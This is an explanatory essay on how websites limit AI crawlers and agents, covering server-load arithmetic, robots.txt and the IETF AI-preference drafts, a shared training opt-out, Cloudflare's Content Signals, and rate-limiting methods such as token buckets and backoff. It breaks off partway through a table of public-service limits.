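# Preference signals, rate limits, signed requests and prices as limits on AI agents

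## Why machines need limits that people never had to be told

A website runs on a server that can handle only so many visits at a time. For most of the web's history, its owner could plan for people, who read slowly and open one page after another. Programs now make a large share of the visits. Some collect text for training AI models, some look up pages to answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot, and some compare prices or book rooms for people. None of these programs is limited to human reading speed. Owners of websites and online services have therefore begun to state what programs may take, using machine-readable files, caps on requests, schemes for proving identity, and prices.

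Much of this comes from an aggregate constraint, which is a limit on what all users together may take from a shared resource when each single act is harmless. A visitor cannot break such a limit alone and usually cannot see how close the total is to it.

### Three thousand readers, three thousand agents

Suppose a server can deliver 100 pages a second, and 3,000 people are using the site. Each opens a new page every 30 seconds, so together they request 100 pages a second, the most the server can deliver. They wait between pages because they are reading, not because anyone told them to.

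Now each of the 3,000 sends an AI agent instead, and each agent opens 20 pages in ten seconds. Together they request 6,000 pages a second, sixty times what the server can deliver. No single agent does anything odd, since 20 pages is about what a careful person might look at before choosing a hotel.

The agents requested no more pages than people would have. At one page every 30 seconds, a person reads 20 pages in ten minutes, so 3,000 people read the same 60,000 pages in that time. The agents did it in ten seconds. If they had started at random moments over those ten minutes, the average load would have stayed at 100 pages a second, so part of the danger comes from many agents starting at once. The rest comes from how little effort another page now takes. A tired person stops after the fourth hotel, but someone who sends an agent hardly notices whether it opened four pages or forty, so the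 total number of requests grows along with their speed.

If N visitors each open r pages a second and a server can deliver C pages a second, then N × r must not exceed C. The most each visitor can open therefore depends on how many visitors there are. With 3,000 visitors and a server that can deliver 100 pages a second, each visitor can open one page every 30 seconds. Even a cap of one page a second for each agent would allow thirty times more traffic than the server can handle.

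### A limit made of cost

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) named limits of this kind "latent structural constraints". Surden, a legal scholar, starts from Lawrence Lessig's observation that four things restrain conduct: law, markets, social norms and structure, meaning the physical and technical facts that make an act hard to carry out. All four work by making an act harder or less attractive. Some structural constraints are deliberate, like a fence, but a latent constraint is a by-product of the technology of the day, which makes certain acts too laborious to do on a wide scale.

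One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Files containing social security numbers and financial details were public, but few people were willing to visit the records office, ask a clerk for them and search thousands of pages by eye. The effort involved protected the people named in the files about as well as a statute might have, so there was little pressure to write one. That protection ended when searchable court documents appeared on public websites, though no one had voted to remove it.

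While it lasts, a structural constraint can be stronger than a law, because it prevents the act instead of punishing it afterwards and needs no police. But it works only by making the act difficult or expensive, so a technology that makes the act easy and cheap removes the constraint, often abruptly. Surden warns that the absence of a rule then does not show that society chose to leave the interest unprotected, since perhaps nobody had yet needed a rule.

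The argument applies well to websites, with one exception. Reading speed, attention and the value of a person's own time limited how much each visitor took, and an owner who never posted a limit for readers did not thereby agree to unlimited traffic. The exception is that a single search through court files can harm the person it exposes, whereas a page request harms no one until thousands of others arrive with it. A ban on the individual request would therefore forbid something harmless.

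The essay also includes a caution against simply ordering machines to behave like slow readers. Surden notes that structural constraints are over-inclusive because they block useful conduct along with harmful conduct, and that a rule replacing them can be narrower. Human slowness limited the load on servers, but it also kept people from comparing forty insurance policies in an afternoon. For Surden, whether to replace a lost constraint at all is a policy question, which the framework identifies but doesn't answer.

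### Requests, copies and the programs that send them

A visit to a page begins with a request, a short message in which a program asks a server for one page or file. The request includes headers, which are labelled lines that give details about it. One header contains the user-agent name, the name the program gives for itself, such as a browser's name or "GPTBot". Whoever runs the program chooses that name, and nothing in the basic exchange checks it. The server's reply starts with a three-digit status code. A 200 means success, 403 a refusal, 404 a missing page, 429 too many requests from the client, and 503 that the server temporarily cannot handle requests.

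The server that holds the original page is the origin. Many owners put a content delivery network (CDN) in front of it, a company's network that serves copies of pages from many origins and filters traffic. If the CDN has a fresh copy in its store, or cache, the origin does no work. Otherwise the request goes to the origin and uses much more resources. Two similar requests can therefore use very different amounts of resources, depending on what other visitors have recently requested.

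An automated client is any program that requests pages or data, and its operator is the company or person who runs it and is responsible for it. The *2025 Year in Review* from the CDN company Cloudflare sorts AI bots by purpose into training, search and user action. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, gather material for building models. Search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot, gather material for an index that a chatbot can search. Both collect many pages on a schedule set by their operator. A user-triggered fetcher, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User or Anthropic's Claude-User, requests a page because a person has just asked an AI system a question.

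Browsing agents operate a website step by step for someone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) describes agents that control a browser in which the user has already logged in, so they can reach pages behind a paywall or an account. According to the paper, site operators before 2024 could identify most bots by traces such as inhuman request rates. An agent inside an ordinary browser leaves far fewer of these traces.

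The names in a server's log don't always show who sent a request or why. Googlebot, for example, crawls both for Google's search index and for AI training. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on two of their own servers and gave each AI service specially tagged addresses, so that they could trace every request regardless of the name it used. Requests from xAI's service looked like they came from an ordinary Mac browser, and they arrived from more than a thousand networks. A request may also use the name of a service that didn't send it. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a log study of a single site, the CDN could not verify one request that used the name Perplexity-User.

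### How heavy the load is

The best-documented case is that of the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a bot's pageview was roughly three and a half times as likely as a human's to generate resource-intensive traffic.

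This happens because human readers concentrate on the same few topics, so a regional data centre can serve them all from one cached copy. Crawlers read in bulk and also visit unpopular pages that the regional centre hasn't cached, so those requests go to the core data centres. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in a laboratory by sending AI traffic through the caching program Varnish. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the share of requests that the cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of the total, and tripled when it made up all of it.

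Human crowds can strain a server too. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the system handled. But many people also played a long video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up completely and pages loaded slowly for some users. The Foundation had built for such spikes, but Mueller and colleagues write that traffic for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because programs were collecting pictures for AI models, and that this growth had used up the spare capacity.

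The 65% figure is inferred from the fact that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript code, as browsers normally do. This test would miss bots that imitate browsers, and some bots did imitate people. According to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, Wikimedia re-examined its 2025 figures and found that many supposedly human visits in May and June had come from bots designed to evade detection. So the 35% figure is probably too low as well, which would make the average bot visit look less expensive and the bots' total larger.

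A Wikipedia editor who writes as HaeB partly blamed the Foundation. Well-behaved users are supposed to download Wikipedia's text as one large file, but there had been no such public file for the images for over a decade. Mueller replied in the comments below the article's reprint that bots also scraped material that was available in bulk, and that their operators probably wanted one tool for every site. Both may be right, in which case a bulk image file would have removed only some of the load.

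Goodwill alone may also fail to keep total traffic down. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller told engineers in 2025 that large companies do not always know how much traffic they generate, since several teams may be taking the same data.

The load had not eased by 2026. In March, the Foundation described an "unsustainable load" from automated requests and announced limits across Wikimedia's APIs, the interfaces through which programs ask for data directly (reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add support for new global API limits*, 2026). In April, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) described the rise in bot traffic as unprecedented and part of a structural shift.

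Smaller sites are less able to absorb crawler traffic. The Linux news site LWN.net reported in January 2025 that AI scrapers were slowing it for every reader, and heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, the deliberate flooding of a site. Eric Holscher of Read the Docs complained in 2024 that crawlers were pulling content aggressively, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Read the Docs hosts software documentation and is generally friendly to bots. The reading list for a 2025 session at the IETF, which writes internet standards, included an article about open-source developers who had blocked entire countries to keep AI crawlers out. These accounts come from the affected sites and seldom establish who ran the crawlers.

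User-triggered fetching has grown faster than crawling, from a much lower base. Cloudflare reports that it rose more than 15-fold on its network during 2025 in a headline, but more than 21-fold from January to early December in the text below. Crawling for training, at its peak, was still 32 times the volume of user-triggered fetching. AI bots, excluding Googlebot, made an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages over the year, so user-triggered fetching was still a small share of all web traffic in 2025.

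The timing of these programs' visits matters more to the arithmetic. ChatGPT-User traffic followed a weekly rhythm and dipped from June to August, when schools were out and many people were on holiday. People still choose when to start these programs, and they tend to do so at the same hours, but the software determines how many pages it then requests.

The studies disagree on that number, largely because they counted different things. Chen and colleagues report that Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti (2026), in *Are LLM Web Search Engines Sustainable?*, found that one question to ChatGPT or Claude can trigger 10 to 40 fetches. Chen's group asked about a single page, supplying its address, and saw a median of one request each from OpenAI and Anthropic and six from xAI. The Social Science Research Council's *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports an average of almost a dozen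 pages for Perplexity's Sonar on open questions. The consultancy RESONEO (2026) captured more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and found that the system had retrieved some 58,000 addresses but opened only 760 of the pages, fewer than one per answer. For the rest, it used titles and short extracts that search engines supplied.

Twenty pages per errand is thus realistic when a system fetches live pages, but far too high when it answers from an index. Stored copies lower the number further, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse pages fetched for one user to answer another's question. Agents also raise the number by repeating searches that a person would usually remember having made. Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, ran a small research agent over a copy of Wikipedia and found that, after the first search in a task, 30.5% of its queries exactly repeated an earlier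 one.

### Where the views part

The mechanisms now in use differ in how they replace the limit that human pace once set. Sites that publish preferences in robots.txt and its AI extensions rely on operators to read and respect them. With rate limits and quotas, the server counts requests and refuses the excess. Signed requests are based on the view that a site must know who is asking before it can treat visitors differently. Pay-per-crawl would use a price to limit requests, as time and effort once did.

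Pattison and colleagues hold that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an authorised agent. Another view is that agents and their operators should respect a site's stated limits even where nobody enforces them.

These views differ on who counts as the visitor when a program visits a site on a person's behalf, whether automated clients obey limits that nobody enforces, and whether quotas and prices, which apply to each client separately, can limit the combined load from all clients.

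## Publishing a preference: robots.txt and its AI extensions

The oldest way to tell programs which parts of a website to leave alone is robots.txt, a text file that the site's owner places at the top level of the site. It lists crawlers and the paths (the parts of an address after the domain name) they should avoid. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator has programmed it to fetch the file first and follow it.

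Such a file is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of what an owner wants, with no means of enforcement. Its supporters think this is enough for most purposes as long as operators act in good faith. The owner of a choir's website can write one in a few minutes in a text editor, as easily as a newspaper can, without paying a CDN, setting up user accounts or identifying visitors. A mistake in the file also does less damage than a mistake in a filter, which can block human readers. The large search engines have followed robots.txt voluntarily since the 1990s.

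Search engines had a reason to follow robots.txt. They needed pages to list, and site owners wanted the visitors who clicked on the results. A chatbot that answers the question itself sends back fewer visitors, so search engines' good record of compliance is weaker evidence about AI companies than its length suggests. Tests of AI crawlers have found uneven compliance.

### A file about places

The software engineer Martijn Koster set out the robots.txt format in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), after discussions on a mailing list for people who wrote web robots. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had crawled very deep trees of generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. Koster noted that no standards body backed the format, that nobody would enforce it, and that future robots might ignore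 it.

The format had two kinds of line, one for the name of a robot and one for a path it should avoid. That worked well for the deep trees and the voting scripts, but not for rapid requests. A site owner could admit a robot or exclude it, but could not set its speed. The year before, Koster had published guidelines advising robot writers to fetch one document a minute instead of one a second.

The IETF made the format a formal standard only in September 2022, with RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three Google employees. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards.) A short file for an invented hotel guide shows how the rules work:

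```
# Hotel guide
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/tips.html
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

The first line is a comment, which crawlers skip. `User-agent: *` opens a group of rules for every crawler that has no group of its own. `Disallow: /search` covers every path that begins with `/search`, so it applies to the site's search results and also to a page at `/searchlight-hotel.html` that the owner may have forgotten about.

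The page /reviews/tips.html matches two rules. Under RFC 9309, the matching rule with the longest path applies. The Allow path has 18 characters and the Disallow path has nine, so crawlers may fetch that page but not the other reviews. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equally long, the Allow rule applies. Crawlers may also fetch any path that matches no rule.

`Crawl-delay: 10` means the owner would like a crawler to wait ten seconds between requests. It is the only line here about how fast to crawl. It is unofficial because RFC 9309 does not define it, though the standard allows crawlers to interpret extra lines. Google ignores Crawl-delay, Microsoft's Bing reads it, and Anthropic promises in its documentation to support it.

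The last two lines form a group for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. A crawler with its own group follows only that group, so GPTBot should avoid the photos but may fetch the search results and all the reviews, which the owner has closed to everyone else. The ten-second delay doesn't apply to it either. Owners can easily make this mistake when they add a group for one AI crawler and expect the general rules to carry over.

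Under RFC 9309, if the server answers a request for robots.txt with a 404, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If it answers with a server error such as 503, a crawler with no earlier copy must treat the whole site as closed, which reduces the load on a failing server. A crawler may normally reuse its copy for up to 24 hours, so an owner who closes a section at noon may see visits there until noon the next day.

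Koster and his co-authors state that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to keep a page private needs a password or similar control, because listing the page in robots.txt doesn't block access and shows anyone who reads the file where the page is. The file's legal weight is a separate question for courts.

### Refusing crawlers by name

When chatbots made training data a public issue, site owners used the tool they already had, robots.txt. In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how to exclude it. Google followed in September with Google-Extended, a name that exists only so that site owners can write rules about AI under it. Googlebot still fetches the pages.

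*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three large collections of training text. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in C4, one of those collections, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service, which are written for human readers, restricted about 45% of C4.

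Many owners had asked for one thing in their terms and another in robots.txt. The format partly explains the mismatch, because an owner could refuse "training" only by listing every crawler that collected data for it. Each new crawler needs a new line, and the owner has to hear of the crawler first. Owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers far more often than those of its competitors, even though they may have objected to AI training in general. Longpre and colleagues blamed protocols that were not designed to express preferences about AI training.

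### A vocabulary of uses

In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group, or AIPREF, to let owners refer to uses instead of company names. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, by the group's chairs (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025), presents this as a way to make things easier for publishers. Under its charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group must produce a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content and a method for reconciling conflicting statements. The charter excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication and the auditing of AI training.

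Even without those subjects, the group struggled, mostly over definitions. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the chairs still saw a reasonable level of consensus, with two issues left. Open Future is the organisation of Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's two editors. But the draft then failed its last call, the final round of comments before a group sends a document on for publication. On 23 September 2025 the responsible IETF director extended the deadline by a year, to August 2026, according to the IETF's history of the group. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), a machine-written account that may contain errors, says the group was "back to square one" by November.

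One difficulty was that an owner who refused "AI training" might also have been refusing to appear in search, since search companies said they train models in the course of producing search results. Agents complicated a category for "AI output", because participants could not tell where the duty to respect the owner's preference ended when an agent read a page and passed the content to another company's system.

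The widest category, "automated processing", would have covered every use by a machine. Supporters wanted it because owners cannot list every future use in advance. Lila Bailey objected that it would also cover screen readers and captioning programs, which disabled people depend on. The group reached no agreement. In March 2026, Nottingham told a meeting that many of the contentious terms had been removed from the vocabulary, according to minutes from the IETF (2026).

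Some critics objected to more than the wording. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, Noble (2026) argued that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet because people need it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. The objection is serious when a refusal is broad and operators follow it. A preference that everyone ignores would not harm researchers or archivists, but it would not help site owners either.

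By August 2026, two categories remained in Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026): `train-ai`, for training models that generate content, and `search`. A September version, still the latest in late November, brought back a third category, `ai-use`. Keller and Thomson warn at the top that none of the text reflects the group's consensus.

The September definitions are narrower than the labels suggest:

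- `train-ai` means changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Training a model that only ranks or classifies pages does not count.
- `ai-use` means giving a page to a generative model as input when the user did not provide it directly. The group has not settled whether pasting a page's address into a chatbot counts as providing it.
- `search` means selecting pages and directing people to them, with a link to the original. Short excerpts are included, but summaries are not.

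Search overrides the other two categories. If an owner writes `train-ai=n, search=y`, a search company may still train models on the page, as long as the models and their output are used only to find pages and link to them. This keeps owners' pages from dropping out of search by accident, but it may surprise an owner who reads `train-ai=n` as "no training".

It is unsettled whether giving a page's address counts as providing the page, and this matters for user-triggered fetchers. Someone who pastes a link and asks for a summary has chosen the page but has not supplied its text. If the link counts, `ai-use=n` does not cover the request. If it doesn't, the owner's refusal applies even though a person asked for that specific page.

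### Combining two statements

The companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), lets owners state a preference in a new robots.txt line, `Content-Usage`, or in a header of the same name that the server sends with a page. Allow and Disallow rules still determine what a crawler may fetch, and `Content-Usage` covers how the content may be used afterwards. A version from August 2026 keeps this division, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026), a Japanese guide for site owners.

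A statement can allow, disallow or omit each use. If no statement mentions a use, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what an operator should then assume. When statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies unless the parties have another way to resolve this.

Suppose the hotel guide's robots.txt contains `Content-Usage: train-ai=y, search=y`. One article includes pictures by a photographer who objects to training, so the server sends that article with the header `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. A crawler that reads both statements arrives at this result:

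| Use | robots.txt | Header | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train-ai` | allow | disallow | disallowed |
| `search` | allow | no statement | allowed |
| `ai-use` | no statement | no statement | unknown |

The article may appear in search but should not be used to train AI models. The operator of a chatbot decides whether the chatbot may use the article to compose an answer.

This rule differs from the one for Allow and Disallow, where the permissive rule takes precedence in a tie. It also differs from the rule for paths in a single file, where the longer path takes precedence. If robots.txt contains `train-ai=n` for the whole site and `train-ai=y` for /guides/, the guides are open to training. But if the server also sends `train-ai=n` as a header with every page, each guide has two separate statements, and the refusal applies. An owner who sets a cautious default in both places can therefore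 cancel the exception for the guides.

The labels are case-sensitive, and if an owner writes `Train-AI=n`, the crawler cannot parse the statement, so every preference in it becomes unknown. A new refusal also has no effect on a copy the crawler already holds, because the crawler uses the robots.txt that applied when it fetched the page.

A private contract can override these published preferences. A publisher might publicly refuse AI training but license its content to one company for that purpose. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record participants asking how such agreements would fit in. In section 3.2 of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson write that where no contract or law applies, the recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences", but they do not say when it should.

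### One opt-out for four companies

While the working group was still debating, four large companies backed a simpler signal, a shared opt-out from AI training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced on 30 October 2026 that they would honour it, as Rijo reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification to the IETF that day and told the AIPREF mailing list that Anthropic had begun building support for it.

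Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. The owner writes an ordinary group under a name that belongs to no crawler:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/
```

An operator's software finds the training preference for a page by looking up this group as though a crawler with that name were trying to fetch the page. Disallow then means a preference against training and Allow means a preference for it, and the longest matching path takes precedence as usual. In this example, the hotel guide states a preference against training on everything except its guides. Google-Extended already worked similarly, but only for Google.

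The old syntax has the practical advantage that existing parsers can already read an additional group. Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it does not recognise, as Sasson notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026), so a `Content-Usage` line would have no effect until Google added support for it.

Under Kelley's scheme, a group for `User-agent: *` never matches the special name, so an owner who has closed the whole site to all crawlers has still expressed no preference about training. No robots.txt file that existed when the draft appeared expressed one either.

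The companies promised different things:

| Company | Start | What the opt-out does |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Has the same effect as disallowing Google-Extended, which covers training and some AI answers |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Covers training, with a separate preference for AI answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Covers training of its foundation models; existing controls such as rules for GPTBot remain |
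| Anthropic | No date | Covers training; work has begun |

Google and Microsoft differ in how they handle grounding, which means giving a model web pages to draw on while it writes an answer. Google-Extended controls both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and on Google's cloud service. According to Sasson, Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training and keep grounding, so if the hotel guide refused training, it would also disappear as a source for Gemini's answers. AI Overviews, the summaries in Google Search, have a separate opt-out. Google added a note about its plans to its crawler documentation on the day of the announcement.

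Microsoft lets site owners decide about training and grounding separately. They can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products while refusing it in the service Microsoft sells to other businesses. Microsoft is retiring NoArchive and NoCache, two older page-level tags that some owners use to refuse AI uses. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives 1 March 2027 as the deadline for replacing them. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all the site's pages, so an owner who converts a few pages as a trial would remove the protection from the rest.

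In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to keep its existing crawler controls alongside the new signal, but it does not explain which would take precedence if a site owner refused training in the shared group and allowed GPTBot in another.

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks coverage of the announcements left out important context. She explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that Kelley's text is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and that the IETF receives more than 1,000 of these a year. The working group had adopted the vocabulary and attachment drafts but had not discussed Kelley's. If owners rewrite their files because the largest AI companies will read them, Kelley's draft may become the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

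Cooper also objects that the opt-out covers only training, when the industry has shifted its attention to how models use pages when answering questions. The group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. Google and Microsoft, which together have nearly the whole web search market, could have backed an equally simple way to allow search and refuse training, but the proposal has no search preference.

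Part of this criticism is stronger for Google than for Microsoft, which has a separate grounding control that covers the use of pages in answers. But that control works only for Microsoft, and owners would have to learn a different one for each company, which is the burden the shared signal was supposed to remove. For owners who object only to training, Kelley's group is still a clear improvement on a long list of crawler names, once the companies implement it.

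### Cloudflare's version

Cloudflare published its own scheme, Content Signals, in September 2025. An owner adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to a group in robots.txt. A third label, `ai-input`, covers giving content to a model that is answering a question. It roughly matches `ai-use`, the category that the IETF group removed and then restored. Cloudflare could release `ai-input` without first negotiating a definition with search companies, publishers and disability advocates.

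Cloudflare could also spread its signal quickly because it manages robots.txt for customers who ask it to. At the launch, it announced that it would add the line, set to allow search and refuse training, to the files of more than 3.8 million domains. It left `ai-input` out of that default, so most of those files contain no preference about the most disputed use.

specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* recommends the line because it separates search, AI input and training, which no shared signal with announced support from AI companies yet does. The comparison also shows its weakness. Cloudflare can put the line in millions of files, but it cannot make other companies' crawlers read it. Kelley's opt-out has promises from four of the companies that matter most, and it covers one use.

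### Permission without a quantity

A page request puts the same load on an overloaded server whatever the visitor does with the page. Sasson points out that a training crawler respecting the shared opt-out still requests the page. `Content-Usage` likewise applies only to pages that crawlers may fetch. A crawler's operator might decide not to collect pages it can't use, but neither mechanism requires that.

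Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to reuse, but the Wikimedia Foundation objects to the volume and cost of crawler traffic. With these signals, it could allow or refuse training, but could not allow it on condition that a crawler fetched no more than two pages a second. Disallow would reduce the traffic only by blocking crawlers from pages that the Foundation wants people to reuse. It also would not cover every automated client, since OpenAI, for example, exempts fetches that a user has triggered.

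The IETF lists a draft on crawlers' conduct, *Crawler best practices*, among the documents related to AIPREF. It reached its fifth version in April 2026, and the group has not adopted it. Earlier versions advised operators to follow robots.txt, identify their crawlers clearly and slow down when a server returns errors. This advice is sensible and might have prevented some of the trouble at smaller sites. But like Koster's 1993 guidelines, it is addressed to the people who run crawlers, and it gives site owners no robots.txt line for stating how much they can serve.

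That leaves Crawl-delay, which applies to each crawler separately. With the hotel guide's ten-second delay, the 3,000 agents in the earlier example would still request pages three times as fast as the server can deliver them. To set a long enough delay, the owner would need to know in advance how many agents were coming.

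## Counting requests and refusing the excess: rate limits and API quotas

A server can count the requests from each client and refuse any above a set number, instead of asking crawlers to slow down. A rate limit caps requests per unit of time, while a quota caps total use over a longer period, such as a day. Quotas usually apply to an account or an API key, which is a code that a service issues to each registered client.

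Rate limits have the advantage of working whatever the operator intends. The server does not have to trust anyone, and nobody has to agree on what counts as AI training, the kind of question on which the IETF's preferences group got stuck. A screen reader stays far below a limit of five pages a second, so it needs no exemption. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose making rate limits the default for AI agents and blocking only malicious behaviour. They argue that a site that blocks every automated client treats a paying subscriber's assistant like a mass scraper.

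The server has to decide which requests come from the same client. RFC 6585, the 2012 standard that introduced status 429, does not specify how. Sites without user accounts often count by IP address, the number that identifies a device or network on the internet. Students on a campus network may share one address and therefore one limit. A crawler that uses a thousand addresses gets a separate limit for each.

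### The token bucket

The token bucket is a common way to count requests. For each client, the server keeps an imaginary bucket with room for, say, 20 tokens. The server adds five tokens every second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

Suppose a client that has been quiet for a while sends 40 requests at once:

1. The bucket is full, so the first 20 requests take one token each and the server answers them.
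2. The bucket is now empty, and the server refuses the other 20.
3. One second later there are five new tokens, so the client can successfully repeat five of the refused requests.
4. After four seconds, 20 new tokens have arrived, enough for all the requests that the server refused.

In any period of t seconds, the client can get at most 20 + 5t answers. That makes 320 in the first minute, and 300 in each later minute if the client never pauses.

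The size of the bucket determines how many requests a client can send in a burst, and the refill rate determines how fast it can keep sending them. Sites need to allow bursts because a person's browser may request dozens of images and scripts to display one page. A site would never refuse the hotel-hunting agent that opens 20 pages in ten seconds, even if 2,999 others arrived at the same time, because each agent has its own bucket.

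The method needs little memory or computation. For each client, the server stores only the number of tokens and the time of the last update. When the next request arrives, it calculates how many tokens to add. Refusing a request still takes some work, so RFC 6585 lets a server under attack drop connections without replying.

### Fixed and sliding windows

Other services count requests within a window of time. If the limit is 100 requests per fixed one-minute window, the server resets the counter at the start of each minute. A client can then send 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00, so the server may receive 200 requests in two seconds without the client exceeding the limit.

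A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests made in the 60 seconds before each new one. After sending 100 requests at 12:00:59, the client has to wait until 12:01:59. To count exactly, the server has to store the time of every recent request, so many services use an estimate. Suppose a client sent 80 requests in the previous minute and has sent 30 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute falls within the last 60 seconds, so the server estimates 30 + 0.75 × 80 = 90 requests and allows another. If the client sent all 80 at the end of the previous minute, the true count is 110 and the estimate is too low.

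### Telling a client to wait

When a server refuses excess requests with a 429, it can add a Retry-After header, which gives either a number of seconds to wait or a date and time. The client receives this information after it has already exceeded the limit.

Many services therefore report the remaining allowance with successful answers too, but they don't do it in the same way. Depending on the service, the same header may contain seconds, milliseconds or a clock time. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two standard headers. A refusal that uses them might look like this:

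```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 20
RateLimit-Policy: "minute";q=100;w=60, "day";q=5000;w=86400
RateLimit: "minute";r=0;t=20
```

`RateLimit-Policy` limits this client to 100 requests (`q`, the quota) in 60 seconds (`w`, the window) and 5,000 in a day (86,400 seconds). `RateLimit` shows that the client has no requests remaining (`r`) for the next 20 seconds (`t`). With only the daily quota, a client could send all 5,000 requests within a few seconds, so Polli and colleagues recommend pairing a long window with a short one.

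A server can also count bytes or simultaneous requests. Counting bytes would suit a site like Wikimedia, where one video can use as much capacity as thousands of articles. The server can use another field, the partition key, to show a client which quota a request used. An AI company whose fetcher makes requests for many people would need that information if a site gave each person a separate quota.

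The server can lower the figures when it is overloaded. In one of the draft's examples, a client has used 40 of its 100 requests and is told that 60 remain. After its next request, the figure is only 20 because the server is running short of capacity. The figures can therefore reveal something about the total load. Polli and colleagues warn owners against revealing too much about their capacity, since an attacker could use the information to overwhelm the server. They also stress that having requests left does not guarantee a client that the server will answer them.

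These headers are not yet a standard. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review* (January 2026), wrote that the technical design seemed sound but marked the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many smaller problems. Polli and colleagues posted a revised version on 23 May, and the draft was still with its working group in July. It was due to expire on 24 November, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless revised.

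### Backing off

Nothing forces a client to wait, so whether AI fetchers do has to be measured. A well-behaved client that receives a 429 waits for as long as Retry-After specifies, even if the RateLimit header gives a shorter time. It can also slow down before it reaches the limit, for example by sending one request every 0.6 seconds when it has 50 left for the next 30 seconds. It should check that the values it receives are reasonable, because a mistaken Retry-After of 1,000,000 seconds would keep it away for more than 11 days.

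If the server doesn't specify a waiting time, the client can use exponential backoff, doubling its wait after each refusal. It might wait one second, then two, four, eight and so on, up to a maximum. This reduces the load from each client, but it doesn't stop many clients from retrying at the same time.

Suppose a server that can answer 100 requests a second refuses 3,000 clients at the same moment. If every client waits exactly one second before retrying, then two, four, eight and sixteen, the retries arrive in five waves. The server answers 100 requests in each wave and refuses the rest, so after 31 seconds it has answered only 500 and has been idle most of the time. With the retries spread evenly, it could have answered up to 3,100 in that time.

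The clients have no way to agree on a timetable, so each randomizes its wait, a technique called jitter. For example, a client whose next wait would be eight seconds picks a random time between zero and eight. If every client's daily quota resets at 18:00, many clients will probably return then, so Polli and colleagues suggest that the server also vary the waiting times it announces.

### What public services count

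Several public services published limits long before AI agents became common. EDGAR is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs databases of medical papers and genes. GitHub hosts software code, and arXiv hosts research papers, not all of them peer reviewed. The table gives the main limits from each service's documentation; those for EDGAR, NCBI and GitHub date from 2025.

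| Service | Limit | Which requests count together | Most in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGAR | 10 a second | One user's, from all machines | 36,000 |
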